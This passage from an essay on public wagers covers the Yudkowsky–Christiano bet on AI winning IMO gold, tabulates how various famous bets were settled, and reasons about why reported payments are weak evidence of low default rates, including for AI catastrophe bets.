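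One bit is a factor of two. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally should, in principle, trust Yudkowsky twice as much if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain much less, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%:

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, but log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

Christiano later thought it reasonable to change the weights very little, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

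Nobody can default on this kind of stake, because other people decide whom to trust. But the loser can refuse to admit losing, and the wording of the bet left some room to do so. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano's version required the AI to exist before the contest. The two versions could have given different results if a company had built a system in the autumn and tested it on that summer's problems. In the comments on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader argued that doing well on the 2024 problems in 2025 should count. Another worried that Yudkowsky or Christiano might admit to being wrong by the letter of the bet but claim to be right in spirit.

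Christiano dealt with this by publishing the conditions under which he would concede. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it would have 4½ hours for each day's problems and get no partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would normally accept the company's own grading if it looked defensible. If Yudkowsky claimed victory based on an attempt made late in 2025, Christiano wouldn't love it but wouldn't think it crazy.

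In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. The contest's graders certified Google's score, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. These results satisfied both versions of the condition. Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor. Yudkowsky had nothing to collect and doesn't seem to have made a formal claim.

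The win was less decisive than it sounds. Christiano had also given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved it, which is why the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the result wasn't entirely clear-cut. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the other five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Christiano might have won if one of them had been harder. However, he had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, so he had committed himself to reconsidering his forecast as well as admitting defeat.

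In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a forum user announced a real-money bet with Michael Vassar on almost the same event, and Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. The forum user appears to have won, based on the 2025 results. There is no clear public record of a payment, though Vassar could easily have paid in private.

### The outcomes together

Two bets from earlier sections ended early. Buffett's opponents conceded a bet whose stakes both sides had already paid, and Srinivasan settled with Medlock and paid more than he owed.

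| Bet | Stake | Term | Security | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Ehrlich | Change in price of $1,000 of metals | 10 years | Reputation | Ehrlich paid $576.07 |
| Koch and Chalmers | A case of wine | 25 years | Reputation | Koch paid on stage |
| Caplan and Steyn | $100 each | Until 2020 | Reputation | Steyn paid, perhaps slowly |
| Buffett and Protégé | $318,250 each | 10 years | Both paid in advance | The charity received $2.2 million |
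| Srinivasan and Medlock | $1 million against one bitcoin | 90 days | Mostly reputation | Srinivasan paid $1.5 million early |
| Barnett and Besiroglu with Tomás B. | $500 each | Under 4 years | Reputation | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu with Helm-Burger | $500 against $1,500 | Under 8 years | Reputation | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Caplan and Barnett | $500 each | 6 years | Barnett prepaid; Caplan's reputation | Open; Caplan expected to lose |
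| Yudkowsky and Christiano | One bit of credit | Under 4 years | None needed | Christiano confirmed his loss |
| Vassar and a forum user | $500 | Until 2026 | Reputation, with a judge | No clear record of payment |
| Pinker and Rees | $400 in total | Until the end of 2020 | Both paid in advance | Unsettled past its deadline |

None of the bets in the table is a confirmed default, though one is unsettled and payment on another is unclear. Several losers paid even though they had an excuse to wait or argue.

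### Why the record is weak evidence

Five losing sides in the table are known to have paid when they could have refused: Ehrlich, Koch, Steyn, Srinivasan, and Barnett and Besiroglu together. Even if these five were a random sample of losers, there would be about a one in 20 chance of all five paying with a default rate of 45%. So these payments don't rule out a default rate high enough to make many of the bets people have made not worth making.

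The bets we know about aren't a random sample either. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that we hear about some bets and not others. A loser who pays can announce it and look honorable, but one who doesn't has good reason to keep quiet, and the winner may not think $500 is worth a public quarrel.

If 20% of losers defaulted, and people heard about 80% of the payments but only 20% of the defaults, defaults would make up about 6% of the outcomes people heard about. Hampden's refusal is well documented because he went to court, and SP Racing's because a newspaper covered it. An unpaid bet between two forum members may leave only an old post announcing the bet.

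A list that includes bets from the day they begin is harder to distort in this way, because readers can see when a result is missing. Caplan keeps such a list publicly, and by the time of the Econlib post announcing it, he had won all 20 of his bets that had come due. His wins don't show that he was paid, and even if all 20 losers did pay, the same calculation would still allow a default rate of up to 14%. The losers also had more reason to pay than someone who loses to a stranger, because Caplan is a well-known economist who writes about his bets.

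Most of the sums were also too small to show how large a debt a reputation can secure. In the earlier example, Ana's good name gave her reason to pay up to $13,900. Ehrlich's $576 is far below the limit for a famous professor, so his payment doesn't show whether he would have paid $20,000. Srinivasan paid far more, but he was rich and wanted publicity.

The people who lost these bets were alive and apparently able to pay, and they still had careers or an audience to protect. The known losers of the AI bets had mostly underestimated AI progress. In a prepaid catastrophe bet, however, the debtor is a pessimist who may still expect the world to end soon. Ehrlich is the closest example of such a pessimist paying, but he had received no money in advance and didn't expect to die before the debt came due.

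As of December 2026, no known AI catastrophe bet with a large stake has reached its final date. Colbourn's first installment to bruce came due in July, but payment has not been publicly confirmed, so it can't be counted as either paid or missed. His second installment and his debt to Grilo are due in January 2028.
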